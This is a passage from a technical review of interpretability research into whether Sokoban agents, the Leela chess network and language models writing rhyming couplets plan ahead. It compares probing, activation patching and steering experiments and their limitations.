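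The method lets the model's remaining layers process the copied vector, so they may compute "York" during the readout instead of finding it already there. Linear readouts, which can compute much less, were clearly less accurate. Accuracy was also higher on more predictable text. For the token after the next, it was 26% where the model gave its next-token prediction less than 30% probability, and 95% where it gave more than 90%. In a fixed phrase or a counting sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6, each item largely determines the following one. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues did not call their result planning.

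Rhyming couplets are a better test because the first line restricts a word that the model doesn't write until the end of the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and recorded the word each model used to end the second line, such as "night". They then trained linear probes to predict this word from the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using 1,000 couplets to train the probes and 200 to test them.

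On ordinary text, which served as a negative control, the probes became less accurate as the predicted token got further away. At eight tokens, they did no better than a prediction from overall token frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far more accurately than this baseline. The vector at the end of a rhyming line therefore often reveals a word about eight tokens ahead, which vectors usually don't do in ordinary text.

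The control does not rule out a simpler explanation. The vector at the line break may contain only the sound of "fright", and the probe may learn that couplets with this sound often end in "night". The probe could then predict "night" even if the model had not yet chosen a word. A baseline that predicts the second rhyming word from the first alone would test this, much as the raw board does in Sokoban. Probes at the first rhyming word approximate such a baseline. Their accuracy peaked in early layers, where the vector still mostly represents the word itself, so part of the prediction seems to need no planning.

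Ma and Rui rely more on comparing probes at two positions, the line break and the first token of the second line. Accuracy was lower at the second position, although both positions can attend to the whole first line. If each position merely accumulated context, the two probes should do about equally well. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap in any layer grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B and clearly positive in the largest models.

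Ma and Rui point out that even a large gap could arise without planning. The line break may attend strongly to the rhyming word and accumulate information about it that no later computation uses. The probe would succeed whether or not the model used that information. This objection is hard to dismiss because, in their patching experiments, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break for its rhyme.

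### What the board supplies

These results differ partly because a board gives each planned move a location. In Sokoban and chess, researchers can look for a move at its own squares, though finding the right ones takes some trial and error. In Leela, for instance, the information is mainly on the squares where pieces land, and much less on those they leave. A future word has no position until the model writes it, so researchers have to choose a position that already exists, such as the line break or the end of the prompt, and may miss a plan that the model stores elsewhere or spreads over several tokens.

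Sokoban also supplies many more labels than the couplets do. Each board has 64 labelled squares, and the probe uses the same 160 weights for all of them. At about 30 moves per episode, 3,000 episodes provide nearly 6 million examples, whereas each couplet provides only one. Ma and Rui's probe also covers the model's entire vocabulary. For Gemma-3-27B, this means 262,208 tokens with 5,376 weights each, or 1.4 billion weights trained on 1,000 couplets. Testing on new couplets guards against simple memorisation, but not against patterns shared across the whole collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the couplets, and Ma and Rui warn that biases in them may inflate the accuracy.

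Chess also has the advantage that an engine can check the best line, so researchers can identify the right third move without relying on Leela. In Sokoban, they can play out a decoded plan and see whether it solves the level. A couplet has no single correct ending, so the label is whatever word the model wrote, and a probe that predicts "light" instead of "night" gets the sound right but the word wrong. Ma and Rui therefore also report how often the probe's prediction rhymes, according to a pronouncing dictionary. This measure is more lenient, but it shows less about planning because the sound follows from the first line.

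In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through graphs, a text task with checkable answers. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For comparison, they trained models on sentences from an artificial grammar, in which the next token depends mostly on nearby ones.

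They avoided probes because a probe's score depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. Instead, they trained a network to compress sets of activations into codes from a limited list, and measured how much one code reveals about another. This quantity is the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Code A summarises the activations on the prompt in all layers but the last. Code B summarises the last-layer vector from which the model later picks a particular token. The sum runs over all pairs of codes, and the result is zero if the two codes are independent. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so results can be compared only within an experiment.

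In the grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding, it stayed high along the path. On short paths, the prompt activations had higher mutual information with the second node after the start than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the connections make the later node easier to predict, which can itself raise the mutual information.

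They also examined whether the models keep track of alternatives. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. For the graphs a model solved, they compared how much its prompt activations revealed about the correct path it did *not* write and about the decoy.

| Training | Short paths: ratio of unused path to decoy | Share solved | Long paths: ratio of unused path to decoy | Share solved |
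|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations contain more information about the unused solution than about the decoy. This is relevant to whether networks compare plans, which the Sokoban and chess probes leave open. But a model that marks every node with a route to the goal would produce the same result without comparing paths, because a correct path reaches the goal and a decoy does not. The objection to probes also partly applies to this method, because the compressing network determines what the codes keep. Like a probe, the method measures only association.

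### Why decodable information may go unused

The problem is clearest for properties of a whole response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, predicted six of them from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal will appear in a story
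- which answer the model will choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer will be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement will match the facts

Dong and colleagues used small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated with the actual ones, and the other four predictions beat random guessing. The probes also worked on other datasets for the same tasks, though less accurately. Within each family of models, the probes were more accurate on larger models. Dong and colleagues consider this strong evidence that a model plans part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt.

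Random guessing is a much weaker baseline than the raw board in Sokoban. Harder questions tend to need more steps and lead to more mistakes, so a classifier that saw only the prompt's text might also predict several of these properties. The same concern applies to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which probes every token of a model's written reasoning for later tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. A probe that predicts the length may be detecting the question's difficulty rather than a plan for answering it.

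Dong and colleagues also probed for two of the properties throughout the response. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan followed by local writing and a final refinement. But they trained the probes on the end of the prompt and then applied them to later positions, so the dip could mean that the model had begun to store the same information in a different form. The later rise could come from clues in the text written so far.

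Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For the four most common animals, a probe on Llama-3 8B reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in all layers but the first, close to the original result. Scores were near 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 32B, and scores for the other Qwen3 models were below 0.5.

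The researchers then paired prompts that led to different animals. They replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other. This exchanged everything that a probe at that position could have read. Yet the model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. (They could not run this test on Qwen3-32B.)

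A likely reason is that the probe's prediction and the model's later choice both depend on the opening sentence, which remains available at the earlier tokens. The model can use that sentence to choose an animal only when it needs to name one. The activations at the end of the prompt would then predict the choice without contributing to it. Alternatively, the model might keep several copies of a plan and use another when researchers overwrite the one at the last token. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there is a plan, because the words before the animal rarely suggest a particular one. In one of their examples, the model writes "a small, curious fox", but many other animals would fit that description.

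In games too, a probe can predict future moves from activations that have little effect on what the network does. Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect on the move Leela chose. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues' direction probes for the box and the agent both predict the future well, but edits based on the box probe redirect the agent far more often than edits based on the agent probe. The agent may work out its own steps from the planned pushes as it goes, so changing a predicted step without changing the pushes has little effect.

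## Intervening on plans in Sokoban and chess networks

Researchers test whether a network acts on the plan that a probe decodes by changing the network's activations and observing its behavior. In Sokoban, they write a different plan into the agent's state. In chess, they have mostly replaced or removed information and measured how much this lowers the probability that Leela plays the right move.

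### Sending the Sokoban agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one, and they tried to make it take the long one. In one set, all the boxes and targets lie in one region, which the agent can reach by either of two paths. In the other set, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either of two routes. Each set has 200 levels, made from 25 designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions.

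The edits use the vectors that the probes had learned, one for each of the four directions and one for "never". Each vector has as many numbers as a layer's cell state at one square, so the researchers can add one to the other:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the cell state at a square, and w is the vector for the answer that the network should represent there. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and repeat this at every time step.
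2. Add the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. For an agent route, this is the first square the agent would step onto, and for a box route it is the box's own square. Repeat this until the agent has stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it.
3. Let the agent play, and count a success only if it solves the level by the long route.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five sets of vectors.

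| Edited layer | Agent route: trained probe | Agent route: random vectors | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often on agent routes. Their success rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the third layer, so some sets must have redirected the agent in many levels. This is probably because these levels offer only two paths, so any disturbance that diverts the agent from the short one sends it down the other. The third-layer result for boxes is harder to explain as the effect of a disturbance, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

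In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed. After four moves, it followed the long route. The researchers had written only the first step of that route into the state, so the network must have filled in the rest.

Success fell when the researchers scaled the vectors too far up or down. Weak vectors barely changed the plan, and strong ones probably pushed the state outside the range the network had learned to handle. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success, much more for agent routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending them in a direction.

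Another of their experiments tested whether an edit to one part of the plan changes another part. It used the corridor levels that the agent fails without thinking time because it pushes the near box onto the target at the entrance. In the second layer, the researchers marked only the entrance square, with the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor, and left the plan for the near box unedited. The agent then solved most of the levels, so it had changed its plan for the box to fit the path. Marking the box itself with a push out of the way worked no better than random vectors in the second layer, but it worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer, or between the second and the third. This is better evidence of evaluation than the two-route levels provide, because the network had to compute what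 the edit implied for a different object.

### A stricter test on hard levels

Handcrafted levels make it easy to see which route the agent has taken, but they differ from the levels the agent normally plays. Taufeeque and colleagues ran their test on 24,000 data points from standard hard levels, and their method can alter any step of a plan. Instead of adding a whole vector, they look for the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the desired answer to a chosen threshold α:

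h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here h is the current activation, p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and h·p is the probe's score. If the score for "up" is 5 and the threshold is 30, the edit adds enough of p to raise the score by 25. If the score is already above 30, the edit doesn't change it. The researchers also set the scores for the other four answers to zero, so that the activation doesn't represent two directions at once. They report that they needed this more precise method to see causal effects on hard levels.

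Edits based on the box-direction probe changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was only 7.1% for edits based on the agent-direction probe and about 5% for those based on the next-box and next-target probes. The researchers tuned the threshold for each probe separately, so a poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference also shows that disturbing the state isn't enough to redirect the agent.

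Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the box edits seemed to fail when the new direction would have caused a simple deadlock, such as by pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. They therefore also report a best-case figure, for which they tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if at least one worked without causing such a deadlock. This raised the rate to 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions.

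The best-case figure supports the deadlock explanation less than it seems to, because an edit is more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts than in a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The average of 49.3% is therefore the better measure of how reliably an edit controls the agent. It is still high for a change to activations at a single square, in levels where there are often good reasons to push the box elsewhere.

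The two research groups got different results from editing agent directions, probably because they used different levels. The edits steered the agent in almost every one of Bush and colleagues' two-path levels, where it can change its route without changing any push. They rarely steered it on hard levels, where the pushes largely determine its route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same contrast among their own levels. In a level with a single box next to its target and two equally good paths, editing the agent direction on the first move made the agent take the path the researchers chose. When more routes were available, box-direction edits guided it better. They conclude that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses the plan for its own steps as secondary guidance.

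### Why the agent returns to a better plan

If the researchers stop editing while the agent is following a poor plan, the agent usually forms a better one. In an almost empty level, they used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four moves, and the agent followed it. On the fifth move, without the edit, the agent switched to a shorter route. A brief edit permanently determined the agent's choice only when two options were equally good.

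Part of the reason is that the network keeps computing its plan at every tick, so it can revise an imposed step just as it revises its own early mistakes. The edit also changes the plan only at the current square of the box, target or agent, so other squares still hold parts of the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradictory information may cause both the return to the old plan and the failures near deadlocks.

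The agent may return to its old route because the new one is worse, which would mean it has in some sense evaluated the new route, or because the neighbouring squares still point along the old route and the old plan overwrites the edit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could write a complete alternative route into the state, stop editing, and compare routes of equal and unequal length. The edit's lasting effect in the level with two equal paths favours evaluation, but this is only one handmade level.

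*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since found individual channels that directly represent future directions of movement, so researchers can intervene more precisely than they could with a probe's vector.

### Choosing chess positions and corrupting them

Nobody has written a new plan into Leela in this way. Jenner and colleagues instead studied which of its activations the right move depends on. They began with the puzzles described above, which Leela solves but Little Demon 2, a much smaller network with 390,000 parameters, does not.

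The researchers then needed a corrupted version of each position, one that looks almost the same but in which the winning move no longer works. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it passed three tests:

- Leela's probability for the original winning move falls below 10%.
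- The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- The position doesn't become much better for the player, since the original move might then lose probability only because a better one has appeared.

From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The small network is thus a test for obvious changes. An added pawn that directly attacks the square where the winning move lands tends to shift even a weak network's probabilities, whereas a pawn that spoils the combination two moves later is likely to shift only a stronger network's.

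They also had to retrain Leela slightly. The original network takes the last eight positions of the game as input, so a corrupted position would have needed a matching false history. The retrained version uses only the current position and plays equally well.

### Patching the square of the third move

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The corrupted position differs at h6. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted run into the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

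In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at h6, as expected, because the inputs differ there. In the middle layers, the effect was largest at h4, where the rook will land on the third move. In the late layers, it was largest at g6, the square where the knight lands on the first move and which Leela uses to score that move.

The same sequence held across the set of puzzles. The researchers measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability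 from 50% to 37%.

### Cutting connections between squares

Patching replaces all 768 numbers at a square, including any that encode which pieces attack or defend it. The result therefore shows that Leela uses information stored at the square, but not exactly which information. Jenner and colleagues obtained more specific evidence by removing individual attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another.

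They first patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads. One of them, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), mattered far more than the others. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set this weight, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In the remaining puzzles, removing the largest weight did less, so Leela must have other ways of using the information.

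By inspecting examples, the researchers also found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after the third move. For instance, if that move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could show which squares it would attack from there.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would move there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that Leela could still represent the move itself. In puzzles with a solution longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Since blocking the heads for other pieces also cuts connections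 from the landing square, its small effect suggests that Leela uses information about a particular piece on that square, not just a general signal that the square is important.

### Effects that depend on the type of position

The filter unintentionally favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Most of them are sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece to set up the winning move. The effects Jenner and colleagues measured were generally much weaker in the other 17%. For L12H12, the pattern reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one between the first and third moves.

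Cruz examined this dependence by labelling positions according to where the moves land, with each new square getting the next number. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, while in a 123 puzzle all three land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles.

The same distinction helps predict the effects of later moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. The effect seems to depend on the relation between the last three moves. It is strongest when the opponent's reply lands where the player has just moved and the player then moves to a new square, as in a 112 puzzle. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's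 landing square to the first move's.

This suggests that Leela reuses a mechanism at different distances, but the pattern has exceptions. L12H12 didn't fit Cruz's hypothesis in 12334 puzzles, and the pattern held only partly in seven-move puzzles. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect in most types of position. That effect is somewhat better evidence of look-ahead to the seventh move than the probe results are, although Cruz places such look-ahead near the limit of what Leela can do.

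L12H12 also contributed more in positions that led to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, contributed more in longer combinations that didn't. A single figure such as 1.88 therefore averages over several mechanisms, and its size depends on which positions the filter selects.

### Two lines of play

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The next two moves in each line had to be nearly forced, the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. The four types of position for which Cruz plots results contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

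With two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves.

The result suggests that Leela represents both continuations and that each supports its own first move, but it doesn't show that Leela compares them before the output. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so lowering one move's raw score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's raw score by 1, A rises to 63% even though its raw score has not changed. Measuring the raw scores would be a more direct test. If patching B's third move also changed A's raw score, the two lines would have to interact inside the network.

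Other evidence suggests that different lines of play interact little. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines. In handmade positions with two different checkmates, L12H12 did connect squares from different lines, but such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They broke its computation into features, suppressed these one at a time and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a 36% probability to a pawn capture, 29% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 26% to another queen move. A network that reliably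 compared the outcomes of its candidate moves would have put nearly all its probability on the checkmate.

Whether Leela searches therefore depends partly on what counts as selection. It seems to develop several short lines and score each first move, and the output step turns the scores into probabilities. This resembles a search with very few branches, but nobody has yet shown that Leela generates alternatives, assigns a value to each outcome and uses those values to choose.

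### Objections to the look-ahead interpretation

Cruz found no strong direct effect, in any type of position, from the opponent's second or fourth move when it landed on a square of its own. This is awkward for the idea that Leela looks ahead, because the opponent's reply in a forced combination makes the next move possible, so its square might be expected to matter too. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The filter keeps only puzzles in which even the small network finds the reply, so Leela may hardly need to compute it. Removing the opponent's best reply also wouldn't make the player's first move look any worse. The second explanation fits the method well, because patching shows an effect only if it makes the correct move look worse.

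A sceptic could instead argue that Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. It might recognise a typical sacrifice from the arrangement of the pieces, and the pattern might include the square of the final move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The piece-movement heads are some evidence for a more flexible process, since the relevant heads change with the piece that makes the third move. But a large collection of patterns might use those heads too. Under Jenner and colleagues' definition, matching such a pattern would still count as look-ahead if Leela represented the future move and its present choice depended on that representation.

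Another limitation is that the original tests used only puzzles Leela solves, because the correct line gives no clue to what Leela represents when it is following a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated the main tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela ultimately gets wrong and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. So the look-ahead signal isn't limited to solved puzzles, and it doesn't always decide the move. Neither set of puzzles shows how often Leela looks ahead in quiet positions, which make up much of an ordinary game.

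### What the methods need from a network

Activation patching requires two similar inputs that call for different outputs. Researchers can make such pairs in many domains, including those without a board, and the network doesn't have to be recurrent. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker chess network to find subtle changes, and a small language model could serve the same purpose for text. Pairs are easier to line up on a board, because square h4 keeps its place in the input when a pawn is removed from h6. Deleting a word from a sentence shifts every token after it, so researchers have to use prompts of equal length or match positions by hand.

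Choosing where to intervene, like choosing where to probe, is harder in a language model because there is no board. Jenner and colleagues could intervene directly on the square where the third move lands and use 61 other squares for comparison, and Bush and colleagues could mark a route square by square. In a language model, researchers may first have to patch each token position in turn to find one that affects the later word.

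## Intervening on planned words in language models

The obvious place to look for a plan in a rhyming couplet is the end of the first line, where the model has read the word it must rhyme with but has not begun the second line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, intervened at this point in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found that it had prepared the rhyme in advance. Later work on other models has produced claims ranging from planning in every model to planning in hardly any.

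### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The researchers traced how the model arrived at "rabbit" using a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates part of the model's computation with features that are easier to label, in this case 30 million of them. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the output at the end of the second line.

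A trace through an auxiliary network is only a hypothesis about the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the model's own activations. They suppressed the features for both candidate words, added a "green" feature from another poem, and repeated this at one token after another. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features alone also changed the words before the final one: the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that "like" had introduced. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

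The injected words often broke the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% therefore measures how reliably Haiku writes towards a word injected at the line break, not how often it places one there itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed them or the model may have improvised.

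Haiku also had an alternative candidate, because it used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". That is more direct evidence of rival candidates than anyone has found in the Sokoban agent. But the experiment does not show that the model searched, which would mean working out where each candidate would lead and choosing the better one. The model may have favored "rabbit" simply because the features for that word were stronger.

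Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

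This extends the finding to a newer model, but with the same poem. Without steering, Opus wrote exactly the same second line as Haiku. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus may have memorised the line from texts about the experiment. If it was reciting the line, it could have represented the last word in advance without composing the line itself.

### Where models keep the rhyme

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's activations, and few open models have good transcoders. Maar and colleagues, in *What’s the plan?*, used simple averages instead. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For every pair of families, they computed a steering vector from 85 lines per family:

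s = 1.5 · (x̄₂ − x̄₁)

Here x̄₁ is a model's average activation at one token and one layer over lines from the original family, and x̄₂ is the same average over lines from the target family. The researchers added s only at that token while the model completed one of the remaining 20 lines.

The experiments covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line produced the target rhyme about as often as the models normally rhyme, except in two models that already rhymed poorly. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

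Ma and Rui had found with probes that many models' activations at the line break predict the coming rhyme. To test whether the models use this information, they paired first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table shows some of their results from replacing the activations in all layers at one token. Each figure is based on 100 samples.

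| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the rhyme word mattered in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the rhyme word's effect dropped and the line break's effect rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of lines, with rates for single pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. A separate steering experiment gave the same pattern, with 85% to 95% of lines taking the new rhyme across layers 30 to 40.

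They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the word to the line break. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attends to the rhyme word, then replaced the outputs of the top heads together. Replacing one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five, all in layers 28 and 30, switched 46% of the lines. In a stricter version, they changed only the rhyme word and passed on only what these five heads read from it. This switched 57% of the lines, about nine tenths as many as replacing the whole vector. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

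An apparent replication of the Haiku result in the smallest models has not held up. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported in April that steering worked at a single token in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, just as in Haiku. According to a July correction, this token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and steering at the line break had no effect. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later found that random features also tend to have their largest effect at the last token, since nothing comes between it and the output. A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless it lies well before the planned word, as it did in Haiku.

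In the same work, Jacopin steered three small models at the line break and let them write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" made it the *first* word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the prompt. The choice of features could explain this, because Jacopin selected features for the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line.

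Patching avoids that problem because it doesn't require features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied the activations at the line break from one poem to the other, in every layer. The fourth line then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected an effect on more than about 1.4% of lines, so in this model, at least, the line break doesn't carry the rhyme.

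### A plan or a prompt?

Intervening on the rhyme word changes the rhyme in most models, but this is poor evidence of planning. Because "fright" is part of the prompt, replacing its activations with those of "fear" has much the same effect as changing the word itself, and any model that can rhyme should then produce a rhyme with "fear". The result shows where the model gets the sound from, but not that it selects the last word before reaching the end of the line.

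A transformer gains little from choosing a rhyming word early, because it can attend to the first line's rhyme word later. Hanna and Ameisen traced this process in Qwen3-14B. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings features for its sound, such as "-ayed", into the second line. These sound features make a word such as "laid" more likely.

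Gemma-3-27B also moves information about the rhyme sound to the line break before it starts the second line. Ma and Rui accepted any word with the right sound, so their result shows that this information has moved one or two tokens along, but not that the model has already chosen "appear" to rhyme with "fear". The features in Haiku represented particular words, but nobody has yet shown representations of particular words at the line break in open models.

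### Whether the rest of the line fits the rhyme

A representation of the sound could still guide the whole line. To test for this backward effect, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the same model to supply the missing word. If the model had written the line to suit the rhyme, it should often supply a word from the right rhyme family, even without being told that the text was a poem.

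All 23 models did so more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their original rhyme. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

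Shared topics could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about the night, and a second line on the same subject may end in "light" without any plan for the sound. Comparing rhyme families doesn't remove this bias. Steering helps by keeping the first line the same, but the average difference between "-ight" lines and "-ing" lines will still include their usual subjects as well as their sounds.

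Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with a different test. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger Qwen3 models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, compared with about 60% for rhyming without steering. Hanna and Ameisen then deleted the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, and steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Steering had changed the earlier words of the second line, but the changes had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

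These tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and all steering, so any success must come from the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen leave the steering on, and its effect may be strong enough to hide a small contribution from the other words. Their test is stricter in another way, because it measures whether the steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line did.

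Both groups also found signs that the backward effect covers only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly influence the output near the end of the second line. Replacing these heads' activations with those from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. In some Qwen3-14B couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a particular word, such as "night", shortly before the model writes it.

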